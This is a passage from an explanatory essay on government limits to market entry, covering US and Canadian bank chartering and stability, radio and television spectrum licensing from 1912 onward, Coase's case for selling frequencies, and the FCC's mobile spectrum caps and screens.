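*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) comes closest to an experiment on entry limits themselves. It uses a nineteenth-century rule that required founders of a national bank to have twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Towns just above and just below that line were otherwise much alike, but opening a bank was harder in the larger ones. The version published in 2022 reports that banks in the towns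 with easier entry lent more, which helped the local economy, but also took more risks and failed more often.

This result supports the charter value argument better than Keeley's does, because the population line was not a response to how local banks were behaving. It also doesn't depend on deposit insurance, which the United States did not have then. But the banks were small and local, with no modern supervision, so the study cannot show how much entry limits would add to today's capital rules. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets* is more critical of the American limits, saying they ended neither bank failures nor unsound practices.

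### New banks since 2010

New banks became scarcer after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 than they had been under the strict rules of the 1940s. Adams and Gramlich, in *Where Are All The New Banks?*, report that the number of new banks fell from well over 100 a year to less than one. Many bankers blamed new regulation. In 2009, for example, the FDIC extended the period of higher capital requirements and closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven, and it did not return to three until 2016. Rules like this impose a fixed compliance cost, which is hardest on a small bank with few customers.

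Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested this explanation with a model of entry decisions from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because the economy was weak and near-zero interest rates narrowed the gap between what banks earn on loans and what they pay depositors. The estimate assumes that founders would have responded to profits after the crisis as they had before it, and Adams and Gramlich could not determine the separate effect of regulation. Still, it suggests that a shortage of new banks does not prove that licensing is strict.

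The shortage of new banks also had different implications for risk than the one in the 1940s. Existing banks keep more of their profits when officials turn away promising applicants, because they face less competition. But when nobody applies because banking pays badly, existing charters are worth less too, so banks have less reason to protect them by avoiding risk.

Bank formation recovered only a little in the later 2010s, and in most years no more than a dozen or so new banks opened. Interest in starting banks revived in 2025, mainly among technology and digital-asset companies. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave preliminary approval to Erebor, a new bank for technology businesses, which also needed deposit insurance from the FDIC. In December the office conditionally approved five trust banks for digital assets, two of them new and three converting from state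 charters. These trust banks hold assets for customers and generally do not take insured deposits or make ordinary loans. They can open without passing the FDIC's "convenience and needs" test, but they add little competition for banks that lend.

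## Was Canada's banking stable because it had few banks?

In 1929 Canada had eleven banks and the United States had more than 25,000. Over the next four years the two economies shrank by similar amounts. More than a fifth of American banks failed, but no Canadian bank did. Canada's banks were few and large, but American law did more than Canadian law to keep new banks out. The comparison therefore does not show that governments make banking safer by turning newcomers away.

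### One office per bank

Canadian banks held federal charters and could open branches in every province. American limits on branching confined many banks to a single office, a system called unit banking. Those limits protected local monopolies but increased the number of banks, because each town needed its own.

Suppose a country has 5,000 towns, each with enough business for two banks. If each bank may have only one office, the country will have 10,000 banks. If banks may branch anywhere, two could serve every town. Residents can choose between two banks in either case. The number of banks nationwide therefore depends on the area to which an entry limit applies, and a strict local limit can lead to a very large number.

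Calomiris and Haber (2015), in *Fragile by Design*, explain the American system as a political bargain. States relied on income from the banks they chartered, as Kroszner and Strahan also found, and earned nothing from banks chartered elsewhere. Some states accepted payments from existing banks to refuse new applicants. From the 1830s, the main supporters of unit banking were small bankers who wanted to keep their monopolies and farmers who distrusted big-city corporations. According to Calomiris and Haber, the farmers also had an economic reason to support it, because a bank with one office in an Illinois corn town had few other places to lend and so was more likely to keep lending to them when the price of corn fell.

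England had a similar problem earlier. Until 1826 the law protected the Bank of England by limiting other English banks to small partnerships. In the crisis of 1825, 73 of about 770 country banks failed.

Canada came to have few banks without a number test. Carr, Mathewson and Quigley (1995), in *Stability in the Absence of Deposit Insurance*, found no binding legal barrier to entry between 1890 and 1966, yet the number of banks fell from 39 to eight. Parliament granted 25 charters between 1900 and 1929, but only eleven new banks got the certificate they needed to open. Three domestic groups obtained charters between 1930 and 1966, but none raised enough capital to start. Carr and colleagues suggest that the market had room for only a few banks of efficient size, much as a high fixed cost limits the number of firms in the model from the first section.

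Most of the banks that disappeared merged with a rival. Twelve failed, roughly one in five of the banks that operated during those 76 years. The government could have kept more banks by blocking mergers, since from 1913 banks needed the finance minister's permission even to negotiate one. Ministers usually gave it, despite public worry about monopoly.

### The Depression and 2008

Wagster's *Bank Capital and Implicit Government Support* (2008) compares Canada and the United States during the Depression. For 2008, the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, reports the American bank failures, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, another think tank, describes the help that Canadian banks received.

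| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in 1929 | 11 | More than 25,000 |
| Failures, 1929–1933 | None | More than 20 percent of banks |
| Public support in the Depression | Treasury loans against collateral, and perhaps an unstated guarantee of deposits | Federal Reserve loans, then deposit insurance and government purchases of bank shares |
| Failures in 2008 | None | 25 banks, with 3.4 percent of the industry's assets |
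| Public support in 2008 | Purchases of insured mortgages, central bank loans and a guarantee of bank debt | Similar measures, plus government purchases of bank shares |

The American bank failure rate in the Depression depends on what counts as a failure. Klausner's figure of about 40 percent, cited in the previous section, may include banks that merged, closed voluntarily or later reopened.

Another 140 American banks failed in 2009. The US Treasury bought shares in hundreds of banks with money from a $700 billion rescue program. Canada's government did not buy bank shares, but it offered to buy up to $125 billion of mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans that investors can trade. A federal agency, the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, had already insured these mortgages, so the government took on little new risk of default. The banks got cash when they could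 not have raised it in the market at a reasonable cost. They also borrowed from the central bank at interest rates near zero. Without this help, some of them might have been in serious trouble, so the fact that none failed makes them look stronger than they were.

### How much did branches help?

Branching makes a bank safer by spreading its loans, but the benefit depends on whether the regions have their bad years at the same time. Suppose that loan losses in each region have a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how much they vary from year to year, and that losses in any two regions have a correlation of ρ. A bank that spreads its loans equally over n regions then has losses with a standard deviation of

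σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a bank lends in ten regions whose losses have a correlation of 0.1, its losses vary 56 percent less than those of a bank in a single region, but only 15 percent less if the correlation is 0.7. Branches therefore protect a bank much better against a bad harvest in one province than against a worldwide depression.

One Canadian bank, the Weyburn Security Bank, lacked this protection. All thirty of its branches were in southern Saskatchewan, so it was as exposed to local harvests as an American unit bank. After poor crops in 1929 and 1930, depositors moved their money to the larger banks' branches. A government inspector judged the bank solvent but urged its manager to sell, and the Imperial Bank bought it in 1931. In a unit-banking state a buyer could not have kept its offices open as branches, so the bank might well have closed.

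Size gave less protection once the Depression became severe. Wagster compared the share prices of four large Canadian banks with those of four smaller ones from 1926 to 1934. If diversification made banks safer, the large ones should have suffered less from shocks. But they lost more than the small banks in the 1929 stock market crash, and about as much when Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. After 1931, Wagster's estimate of the fair price for insuring deposits rose from close to zero for both groups to about 3 cents per dollar at the large banks and 1 cent at the small ones.

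These results come from only eight banks, and even the small ones had branch networks, so they cannot show whether Canada would have done worse with thousands of single-office banks, though it very likely would have. Wagster attributes much of Canada's stability up to 1931 to new capital. Canadian banks increased their capital by about 30 percent between 1927 and 1930, mostly in 1929.

### Were the banks solvent in the 1930s?

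A bank whose assets are worth less than its debts can stay open as long as its depositors do not all withdraw their money and the regulator does not close it. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993), in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922-1940*, restated the banks' accounts at market values and concluded that only one surviving bank was solvent during the Depression. They argue that the others stayed open because the government implicitly guaranteed all deposits, stood ready to lend and encouraged weak banks to merge. National branching made this policy easier to run by reducing the number of banks and the competition between them. If they are right, Canada's few banks were stable mainly because the public bore the risk.

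Carr and colleagues objected that Kryzanowski and Roberts had marked the loans down in line with falling securities prices and economic activity. A borrower's business can lose half its value without costing the bank anything if the bank holds enough collateral and can ask for more. Carr and colleagues also had direct evidence from the Bank of Nova Scotia, the fourth-largest bank, whose books auditors re-examined in 1944. It lost $15.95 million from 1931 to 1935, or 46.7 percent of its published capital and reserves. In the worst year, 1931, it lost $6.26 million and made too little profit to cover any of the loss. It survived because it had $8.86 million in unpublished reserves.

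The audit is good evidence that this bank was solvent but little evidence about the others, and Kryzanowski and Roberts had already counted one bank as solvent. They answered in *Perspectives on Canadian Bank Insolvency during the 1930s* (1999) that nothing in the new evidence contradicted their argument, because accounting records do not show what assets would have fetched in the market. Wagster's later estimates fall between the two positions. They suggest that in 1932 and 1933 the large banks were insolvent at market values and the small ones had no equity left, but that both groups were solvent in the other years from 1926 to 1934.

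Carr and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that depositors had no guarantee before the Depression. The Home Bank of Canada, which had 71 branches, failed in August 1923 because of fraud by its managers and directors. The finance minister had received warnings in 1916 and 1918 that the bank's published accounts were false, but he accepted the managers' assurances that they would put things right. Depositors got back 47.3 percent of their money, and almost half of that came from compensation that Parliament approved two years later. Depositors in the Farmers' Bank, which failed in 1910, lost everything, and those in the Bank of Vancouver lost 88 percent in 1914.

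But all three banks were small. The Home Bank held about 0.9 percent of the public's deposits and the other two far less, so their failures are a poor guide to what the government would have done if one of the largest banks had collapsed in 1932. When La Banque Nationale, with almost 2 percent of deposits, was in danger in 1924, the province of Quebec lent $15 million to the bank that took it over. Carr and colleagues think that Quebec mainly wanted to preserve two French-speaking banks, not to protect depositors. Whatever the motive, the public loan prevented a failure. In a country with few banks, failures may be rare partly because they would do too much damage for the government to allow them.

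Carr and colleagues also argue that depositors watched their banks closely because their deposits were not insured. Canada began insuring deposits in 1967, after long opposition from bankers and federal governments, according to CDIC's history *From Next Best*. The first bank failures since the Home Bank came in 1985, but they give the argument little support. The two that failed, the Canadian Commercial Bank and the Northland Bank, were young Alberta banks that had lent heavily to local real estate and energy businesses. Like the Weyburn bank, they depended on one region, and a fall in oil prices would have hurt them with or without insurance. Parliament then repaid even the depositors whose money was not insured.

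### Why 2008 was different in Canada

The largest Canadian banks were not unusually cautious before 2008 by the standard measures. In *Why have Canadian banks been more resilient?*, Ratnovski and Huang report that these banks' balance sheets looked much like those of banks in other rich countries, except that more of their funding came from deposits. Banks that depended on wholesale funding, which is short-term borrowing from other financial companies, got into trouble when those lenders stopped lending, while depositors are slower to withdraw their money. *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (Huang and Ratnovski, 2009) tested this on 72 of the largest commercial banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the share of deposits in a bank's funding was a robust predictor of how well it came through the crisis.

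National branch networks helped Canadian banks attract household savings, so the freedom to branch probably contributed to their safety again in 2008. Having few banks was not enough to keep a banking system stable. Britain also had a handful of large banks with national branch networks, and its government had to take a majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. Northern Rock, a British lender that relied heavily on wholesale funding, had a depositor run in 2007.

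Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, put more weight on which activities regulators supervised. Canada's big banks had taken over most mortgage lending and investment banking, so one federal regulator could supervise the activities most likely to cause a crisis. In the United States, where banks had long been small and fragmented, much of this business had grown up in investment banks and money market funds, and several regulators shared oversight of finance. On this account, concentration helped because it kept risky business under one regulator, but only in combination with close supervision by that regulator.

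Mortgage rules also differed. Canadian law requires banks to insure a mortgage if the buyer makes a small down payment. In the United States, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, were accepting down payments of 3 percent by the mid-1990s instead of the customary 20. Calomiris and Haber attribute this to a bargain in which merging banks promised credit to community groups in return for political support, and the groups then lobbied for mandates on the two companies. Others dispute that explanation, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that the law behind those promises was not a significant cause of it. Lending standards differed whichever explanation is right, and a country with many banks could adopt the Canadian insurance rule.

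### What Canadians pay for having few banks

A few banks with national networks can still compete in each town. Historically, Canadian banks kept a smaller gap between loan and deposit rates than American banks did, especially in remote areas, according to Calomiris and Haber. From 1990 to 2009, Canadian bank lending to firms and households averaged 97 percent of national income, nearly twice the American ratio. This comparison somewhat overstates Canada's lead, because Americans borrow more from bond markets and non-bank lenders. Calomiris and Haber think politics also restrains the banks. Parliament reviews the law governing them every five years (every ten until 1992), so a bank that overcharges voters risks harsher rules.

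Six banks now hold about 90 percent of Canada's banking assets, and further mergers could make business loans more expensive. In 1998 Canada's finance minister refused two mergers among the country's largest banks. After the two largest banks in New England, Fleet Financial and BankBoston, merged in 1999, interest margins on business loans rose by one percentage point. The companies most affected were too big to borrow from small local banks and too small to borrow on world markets.

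Small businesses seem to have the strongest complaint. Social Capital Partners' *Market study submission* lists weak competition among banks as one of several reasons why small and medium-sized companies struggle to borrow. The group, which campaigns for wider business ownership, does not estimate how much of the problem comes from having few banks. Its *Built to Exclude* (2026) compares Canada with countries that have other kinds of lender alongside the commercial banks, such as Germany's public savings banks. It also points to American and British rules for credit unions that vary with a lender's size and risk.

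The established banks say they want easier entry too. The Canadian Bankers Association, their lobby group, recommends lighter burdens for new institutions and proportionate rules for small and medium-sized banks, as long as the system stays stable. Stigler's theory would not predict this from an industry with few firms, though the association also recommends capital rules that would let existing banks lend more. Lighter rules would reduce the fixed compliance cost that keeps small lenders out. They would also bring in more banks like the two that failed in 1985, unless the new banks could spread their loans beyond one region.

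## Was radio spectrum too scarce for open entry?

A new bank may take customers from an old one, but it cannot stop the old one from operating. A new radio station that broadcasts on an occupied frequency may prevent nearby listeners from hearing the existing station. The American government licensed broadcasters to prevent this interference, and the courts relied on that reason for decades. Someone had to keep the stations apart, but that doesn't explain why there were so few of them or why officials chose who ran them.

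### Why two stations spoil each other

A radio receiver picks up every signal on the frequency it is tuned to. If one signal is much stronger than the others, the listener hears it clearly. If two are similar in strength, the listener hears both at once, often with a whistle caused by the slight difference between their frequencies.

Suppose two equally powerful stations share a frequency and stand 100 miles apart. Suppose also that a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, and that clear reception requires the wanted signal to be 100 times as strong as the other. On the line between them, a listener d miles from the first station hears it clearly only if

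((100 − d)/d)² ≥ 100

which means that d can be at most about 9 miles. For more than 80 miles in the middle, nobody hears either station properly.

If the second station raises its power tenfold, its clear range grows to 24 miles and the first station's shrinks to 3. If the first station then does the same, both return to 9 miles and pay more for electricity. Each station gains range by raising its power, whatever the other does, but neither gains when both do it. Real signals fade less regularly, but the incentive is the same.

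### From open entry to the Radio Act of 1927

The Radio Act of 1912 required private operators to get a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Interference was rare until broadcasting began around 1920. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's history in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), several hundred stations were operating by 1923, all on two frequencies. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, began assigning stations specific frequencies within a band of 96 channels. By November 1925 almost 600 stations filled every channel, many of them sharing, and another 175 applicants were waiting. A national radio conference that month opposed further cuts to stations' hours and power. It also opposed widening the band, which would have taken frequencies from other services, and asked Congress to act.

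Meanwhile the courts took away Hoover's authority. In 1923 an appeals court held that he could not refuse a license to a qualified applicant because its station would cause interference. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that he could not penalize the Zenith company for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and the next day Hoover gave up and asked stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air by the following February, on any frequency they liked. Older stations changed frequency and raised their power, as one would expect from the example above.

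Congress passed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927, creating a five-member Federal Radio Commission that could grant a license if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission could turn away applicants and also close existing stations, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to close stations in 1933. Broadcasters expected closures early on. In 1928 a trade journal proposed a fee on license holders to compensate the stations that would lose their licenses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934.

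### What scarcity allowed the government to demand

The 1943 case was about radio networks, which supply programs to many stations. NBC and CBS owned 18 stations between them, including some of the country's most powerful, and controlled much of the broadcasting day at others through five-year contracts. The FCC announced it would refuse a license to any station whose network contract ran longer than two years or stopped it from carrying another network's programs. It also barred a network from holding two licenses in the same area.

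The networks sued and lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to two. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the spectrum "simply is not large enough to accommodate everybody". The government therefore had to choose among applicants. When two qualified companies wanted the same channel, engineering criteria alone could not decide between them, so the FCC could compare the service each would offer. The Court held that refusing a license on public-interest grounds did not violate free speech, but said that choosing applicants by their political views would raise a wholly different issue.

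Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the FCC was using its power over individual licenses to regulate an entire industry, which Congress had never authorized. The National Association of Broadcasters exaggerated when it said in *What the May 10th Supreme Court Decision Means* (1943) that the ruling gave the FCC "complete control" of radio, since the law barred the FCC from censoring programs. The rules were also meant to help newcomers. A network needs no frequency of its own, but the shortage of good stations also limited the number of networks, because a network that tied up those stations could keep rivals out.

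In 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the argument to what stations broadcast. Under the fairness doctrine, the FCC required stations to cover public issues and to present opposing views fairly, at their own expense if necessary. A Pennsylvania station, WGCB, had carried a 15-minute program in which a preacher attacked the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered the station to give Cook time to reply. The Court upheld the order. If 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, the Court reasoned, the government must turn away 90, and those it chooses have no better right to speak than the rest. The government could therefore treat a license holder as "a proxy or fiduciary" for the community. The Court suggested that the government could also have made applicants share each frequency by the day or week.

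The broadcasters replied that technology had ended the scarcity. The Court answered that new uses, such as police radio and air navigation, had grown along with the supply of frequencies. Its better answer was that the government had chosen the established stations first, which let them build audiences and network ties, so a newcomer would be at a disadvantage even if it found an empty channel.

### Coase's argument for selling frequencies

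The economist Ronald Coase had already rejected this reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that almost everything of value is scarce. Land, labor and steel are limited too, yet the government does not hold hearings to decide who gets them. Buyers compete on price, and the resource goes to whoever will pay most. Scarcity therefore requires some way to choose among claimants, but officials don't have to make the choice.

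Coase then argued that interference comes from undefined rights. If one person could grow wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, the result would be as chaotic as radio in 1926. The law prevents this by giving the land to one owner who can keep others off, so the government doesn't need to run the fields. A right to use a frequency at a certain power, in a certain place and at certain hours would do the same for radio.

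Coase next argued that the right amount of interference is not zero. Suppose that more power would earn one station $50,000 and cost its neighbor $80,000 in lost advertising. If the neighbor has a right to a clear signal, the first station cannot afford to buy it out. If the first station has a right to the extra power, the neighbor can pay it $65,000 not to use it. The power stays low either way. If the neighbor would lose only $30,000, the power goes up either way. The legal right determines who pays whom, but the stations reach the more valuable arrangement provided that bargaining costs little. Economists later generalized this result as the Coase theorem.

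Two stations can make a deal, but the owner of a transmitter that disturbs thousands of small users would have to negotiate with all of them, which could be expensive. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that Coase wanted to compare the costs of markets with those of regulation. He expected markets to do better in most cases, but did not assume that they work perfectly.

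Finally, someone has to hold the rights first, and Coase proposed that the government sell them. It was giving away licenses that their holders then resold with their stations at market prices, so the first holder kept money that could have gone to the public. Coase also thought prices would be especially useful for comparing very different uses of the same frequency. In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reprints, he listed police, taxis, oil companies and film crews among the rivals for a single frequency. Leo Herzel, a law student, had made a similar proposal in 1951. Officials, broadcasters and communications experts dismissed the idea, many of them because they thought it was technically impossible to define airwaves as property.

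### Was the 1927 law a mistake or a bargain?

The economist Thomas Hazlett disagreed with Coase's view that lawmakers had simply reasoned badly. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1987), he argued that politicians understood the difference between preventing interference and choosing broadcasters, and combined the two on purpose. Hoover had distinguished them publicly in 1925, when he suggested that the federal government control wavelengths and power but leave local communities a large voice in who could broadcast. On this view, scarcity was mostly a result of political control and a pretext for it, because the Constitution would not otherwise have let the government license the press.

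Hazlett's best evidence is a 1926 Illinois case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. The judge ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an older station's frequency because the first user had a prior right. According to Moss and Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), Hazlett argued that the courts were starting to create the kind of property rights that Coase later wanted, and that Congress stepped in to stop them. In his account, incumbent broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for barriers to new stations, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. Hazlett also suspected that Hoover let the chaos of 1926 develop to put pressure on Congress, since Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling.

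The *Oak Leaves* rule would also have restricted entry. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, so if stations in a city had to be 50 kilocycles apart, only 20 could have broadcast at a time. The Chicago area had more than 40. Property rights would have settled which stations could stay without keeping the market open to everyone.

Moss and Fein reject both explanations. They agree with Hazlett that Congress knew about property rights, but think lawmakers sincerely feared that a few owners would control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, people could start new ones, but if it bought the broadcasting stations, nobody could start others. Senator James Couzens worried that one company could buy up Chicago's stations. Congress also barred foreigners from holding licenses, an unlikely provision in a law written to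 benefit incumbents, because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations.

The foreign-ownership ban is good evidence against the simplest version of Hazlett's theory, but Moss and Fein rely heavily on speeches, and a politician doing a favor for broadcasters would also have talked about the public interest. The fear of monopoly doesn't fully explain the law either. Congress could have addressed that fear by selling frequencies and limiting how many one owner could hold, as regulators later did for mobile carriers. Whatever lawmakers intended, the law protected existing stations from newcomers.

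### How the television plan made stations few

Regulators determine how many television stations can operate by choosing how much spectrum to give television, how wide to make each channel and how far apart to place stations on the same channel. In 1948 the FCC stopped approving new television stations while it studied interference. Its 1952 plan assigned specific channels to specific cities, using 12 channels in the very high frequency (VHF) band and 70 in the ultra high frequency (UHF) band.

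Neighboring cities could not use the same channel, so 12 channels allowed fewer than 12 stations per city. Four cities close together, for example, could have three stations each. The FCC could instead have licensed 12 powerful stations that each covered all four cities, giving every viewer 12 choices. It preferred to give many communities their own stations, which left each viewer with fewer choices.

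*Red Lion* includes a table of the FCC's figures for commercial channels in August 1968, grouping the 100 largest markets by size. A channel counts as vacant if nobody was using it, had permission to use it or had applied for it.

| Markets by size | VHF channels | VHF channels per market | Vacant VHF channels | UHF channels | Vacant UHF channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 | 4.0 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
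| 11–50 | 117 | 2.9 | 0 | 118 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 107 | 2.1 | 0 | 134 | 57 |

The smaller markets had about two VHF channels each, so a third national network often could not find a VHF station to carry its programs, and a fourth had almost no chance. The UHF channels were a poor substitute because most television sets of the 1950s could not receive them, which is why 84 of them were vacant in 1968 while every VHF channel was taken. Viewers had few stations partly because the FCC had put most of the channels in the UHF band.

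### What wore the limit away

Cable television carries programs by wire, so it can add channels without using broadcast spectrum, but the FCC still held it back in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1968 because cable was closely connected to broadcasting. Hazlett saw this as proof that regulators were protecting stations from competition, since nobody could claim that wires were scarce. Cable was brought under the FCC's rules for a time, whereas money market funds took depositors from banks while staying outside bank regulation.

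Satellites added far more capacity once the FCC opened higher frequencies. In January 1996 it auctioned two direct broadcast satellite licenses covering 500 megahertz, slightly more than the 82 channels of the 1952 plan combined. The internet later let anyone distribute sound and video without a broadcast license. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, but the Supreme Court never overruled *Red Lion*. According to Shapiro's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission 395 U.S. 367 (1969)*, the Court came to rely on the idea that broadcasts intrude into the home, rather than on scarcity.

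The government changed how it chose license holders more slowly. From 1927 to 1981 the Federal Radio Commission, and later the FCC, compared applicants in hearings. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) lists more than two dozen failed proposals to charge for licenses, starting in 1927. When the FCC had to award more than 1,400 cellular telephone licenses, Congress refused to allow auctions but permitted lotteries. Firms known as application mills prepared the paperwork for people who had no plans to run a telephone company, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. The winners could then sell their licenses, so who ended up with them still depended on the market.

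Congress finally authorized auctions in 1993, partly to raise money. The first began on July 25, 1994, and sold ten national paging licenses for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding. By the end of 2008, according to Hazlett and colleagues, the FCC had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licenses for $52.6 billion. Some early winners went bankrupt before paying in full.

Congress at first kept over-the-air radio and television out of the auctions. Hazlett argues that this was because politicians and regulators wanted to keep their influence over programs. The exemption fits equally well with Moss and Fein's argument that lawmakers always thought broadcasting was politically different from other uses of the spectrum.

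Auctions also left the FCC in control of the number of licenses and what their holders could do with them. In 1998 a UHF television station still could not switch to mobile telephone service, no matter how much more that would have been worth. Hazlett and colleagues warn that auctions may even make artificial scarcity worse, and the model from the first section shows one way this could happen. With a fixed cost of 1 and an interest rate of 10 percent, a single license would sell for up to 350. Two would bring in 300 in total, three would bring in 240, and eleven would bring in nothing, because competition would eliminate the profit. A government that sells licenses to raise money therefore has a reason to issue few of them.

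## How did regulators decide how many mobile carriers there should be?

In the United States, the FCC at first licensed only two mobile carriers in each area, as a compromise between competition and capacity. It gave those licenses away, so money was not the reason for the limit. In the 1990s it replaced the fixed number with a minimum, which proved hard to keep. Most Americans could choose between two carriers in 1990 and among five or more in 2000. By late 2026 only three companies were running national networks that they planned to keep.

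### Two licenses per market

A cellular system divides a city into small areas, each with a low-power transmitter, so that the same frequencies can carry different calls a few miles apart. In April 1981 the FCC set aside 40 megahertz (MHz) for these systems and split it between two carriers in each market. Gregson recounts the dispute behind that decision in *Cellular licenses*. Some people wanted AT&T, which had developed the cellular idea, to have all the spectrum. Motorola and the paging companies wanted competition. The FCC worried that if there were too many carriers, each would have too little spectrum to offer good service.

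The commissioners' papers from that month, including the *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981), also contain an engineering argument. Every carrier needs some channels to control calls, so each additional carrier leaves fewer channels for conversations.

The local telephone company got one license, and other applicants competed for the second. By 1992 two carriers were operating in each of 734 markets. GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992) reports that their best prices were very close, and often nearly identical, in about two thirds of markets. In the rest, the gap averaged 22 percent. GAO found no evidence of collusion, but similar prices can result from either strong competition or none. To tell which was the case, GAO would have needed data on costs and profits, which the FCC did not collect.

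GAO expected new services to bring more competition only if new companies provided them. It therefore advised the FCC to give newcomers first preference when licensing Personal Communications Services (PCS), a rival mobile phone service at higher frequencies. The FCC described cellular service in 1995 as "less than fully competitive" and allocated 143 MHz to PCS, almost three times the cellular allocation. It auctioned six PCS licenses in each area and at first limited how much of this spectrum the local cellular carriers could buy.

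### How a spectrum cap sets a minimum

Auctions alone could not guarantee more carriers, because the two existing ones might have bought the new licenses or the companies that won them. In 1994 the FCC adopted a spectrum cap, which limited each company to 45 MHz of radio spectrum in any one area.

The cap covered about 180 MHz in each area. Cellular had 50 MHz by then, PCS had 120, and the FCC counted 10 from specialized mobile radio, a dispatch service that the company Nextel had turned into a telephone service. If S is the total spectrum and C is the cap, then n carriers can hold at most nC. Using all the spectrum therefore takes at least

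n ≥ S/C

carriers, rounded up to a whole number. The table works this out for the caps that the FCC considered in 1999. Its last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, for the most concentrated market that each cap allows. The shares here are shares of spectrum. At the time, the Justice Department treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

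| Cap (MHz) | 180 ÷ cap | Fewest carriers | Concentration index | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.0 | 4 | 2,500 | The rule from 1994 |
| 55 | 3.3 | 4 | 2,870 | Adopted for rural areas in 1999 |
| 70 | 2.6 | 3 | 3,520 | Proposed by the carrier Omnipoint |
| 90 | 2.0 | 2 | 5,000 | Proposed by a rural carriers' group |

The second row shows a weakness in the arithmetic. Three carriers with 55 MHz each would leave only 15 MHz for a fourth, which the FCC thought might be too little for that carrier to matter as a competitor. The formula also assumes that license holders build networks. At the end of 1998, the two cellular carriers held a little over a quarter of the spectrum but still had about 86 percent of the country's mobile customers.

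The spectrum cap stopped existing companies from getting bigger so that there would be spectrum left for others, whereas a number test keeps newcomers out.

### Were four carriers better than three?

The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999) records an argument over whether the fourth carrier mattered. Consultants for Bell Atlantic, a large incumbent, found that prices fell sharply when a third carrier entered a market but hardly at all when a fourth and fifth did. A trade association that favored keeping the cap submitted a study by the Yankee Group, a research firm, that found the opposite. In New York, the average price per minute fell 18 percent after the first PCS carrier arrived and another 30 percent after the second, or 43 percent in all. Neither study settles the question, because both sides had a stake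 in the answer and prices were falling in most of the country anyway.

The FCC also cited a model by the economist Reinhard Selten in which companies choose whether to form a cartel. With up to four competitors, they always do. With five, the probability drops to 22 percent, and with six or more it is about 1 percent. The FCC did not claim that the model described mobile telephony. If the model did apply, a cap that guaranteed only four carriers would have been too loose to prevent a cartel, and the protection in the late 1990s would have come from the fifth, sixth and seventh carriers that some cities had.

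### Why the FCC dropped the cap

The FCC kept the 45 MHz limit in 1999, noting that very few carriers had reached it. Two years later, it voted 3–1 to raise the limit to 55 MHz everywhere and end it on January 1, 2003. By then the cap was holding back Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream, which were at or near 45 MHz in several markets and welcomed the vote (Nobel, 2001, *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*).

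In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), the FCC explained why it was ending the fixed limit on spectrum holdings. About 75 percent of Americans lived in a county with five or more carriers, and 91 percent in one with at least three. Mobile phone prices had fallen 12.3 percent in 2000, while consumer prices overall rose 3.4 percent. A 1996 law required the FCC to repeal rules that competition had made unnecessary. The FCC concluded that it could instead review spectrum purchases case by case, which would let it approve useful deals that a fixed limit would block.

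Michael Copps, the commissioner who voted against repealing the spectrum cap, wrote that almost every industry leader he had spoken to credited it with an important part in the industry's success (*Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, 2001). If they were right, the FCC was treating the cap's results as a reason to abolish it. The FCC also acknowledged that spectrum was still a significant barrier to new carriers in cities and that tacit collusion becomes more likely as the number of competitors falls.

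### From a limit to a screen

The United States had six national carriers when the FCC voted to repeal the cap and four by the end of 2005. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and later took the AT&T name, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. When it reviewed the Cingular deal, the FCC introduced a spectrum screen, which meant looking more closely at any area where the merged company would hold 70 MHz or more, about a third of the spectrum then suitable for mobile phones. The FCC raised the threshold as more spectrum became available, but kept it at about a third of the total.

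Under the old cap, no carrier could hold more than a quarter of the spectrum, which left room for four equal companies. A screen at a third lets three companies hold nearly all of it without closer review. The screen is also weaker than the cap because a company above a third can still win approval, sometimes by selling licenses in a few areas.

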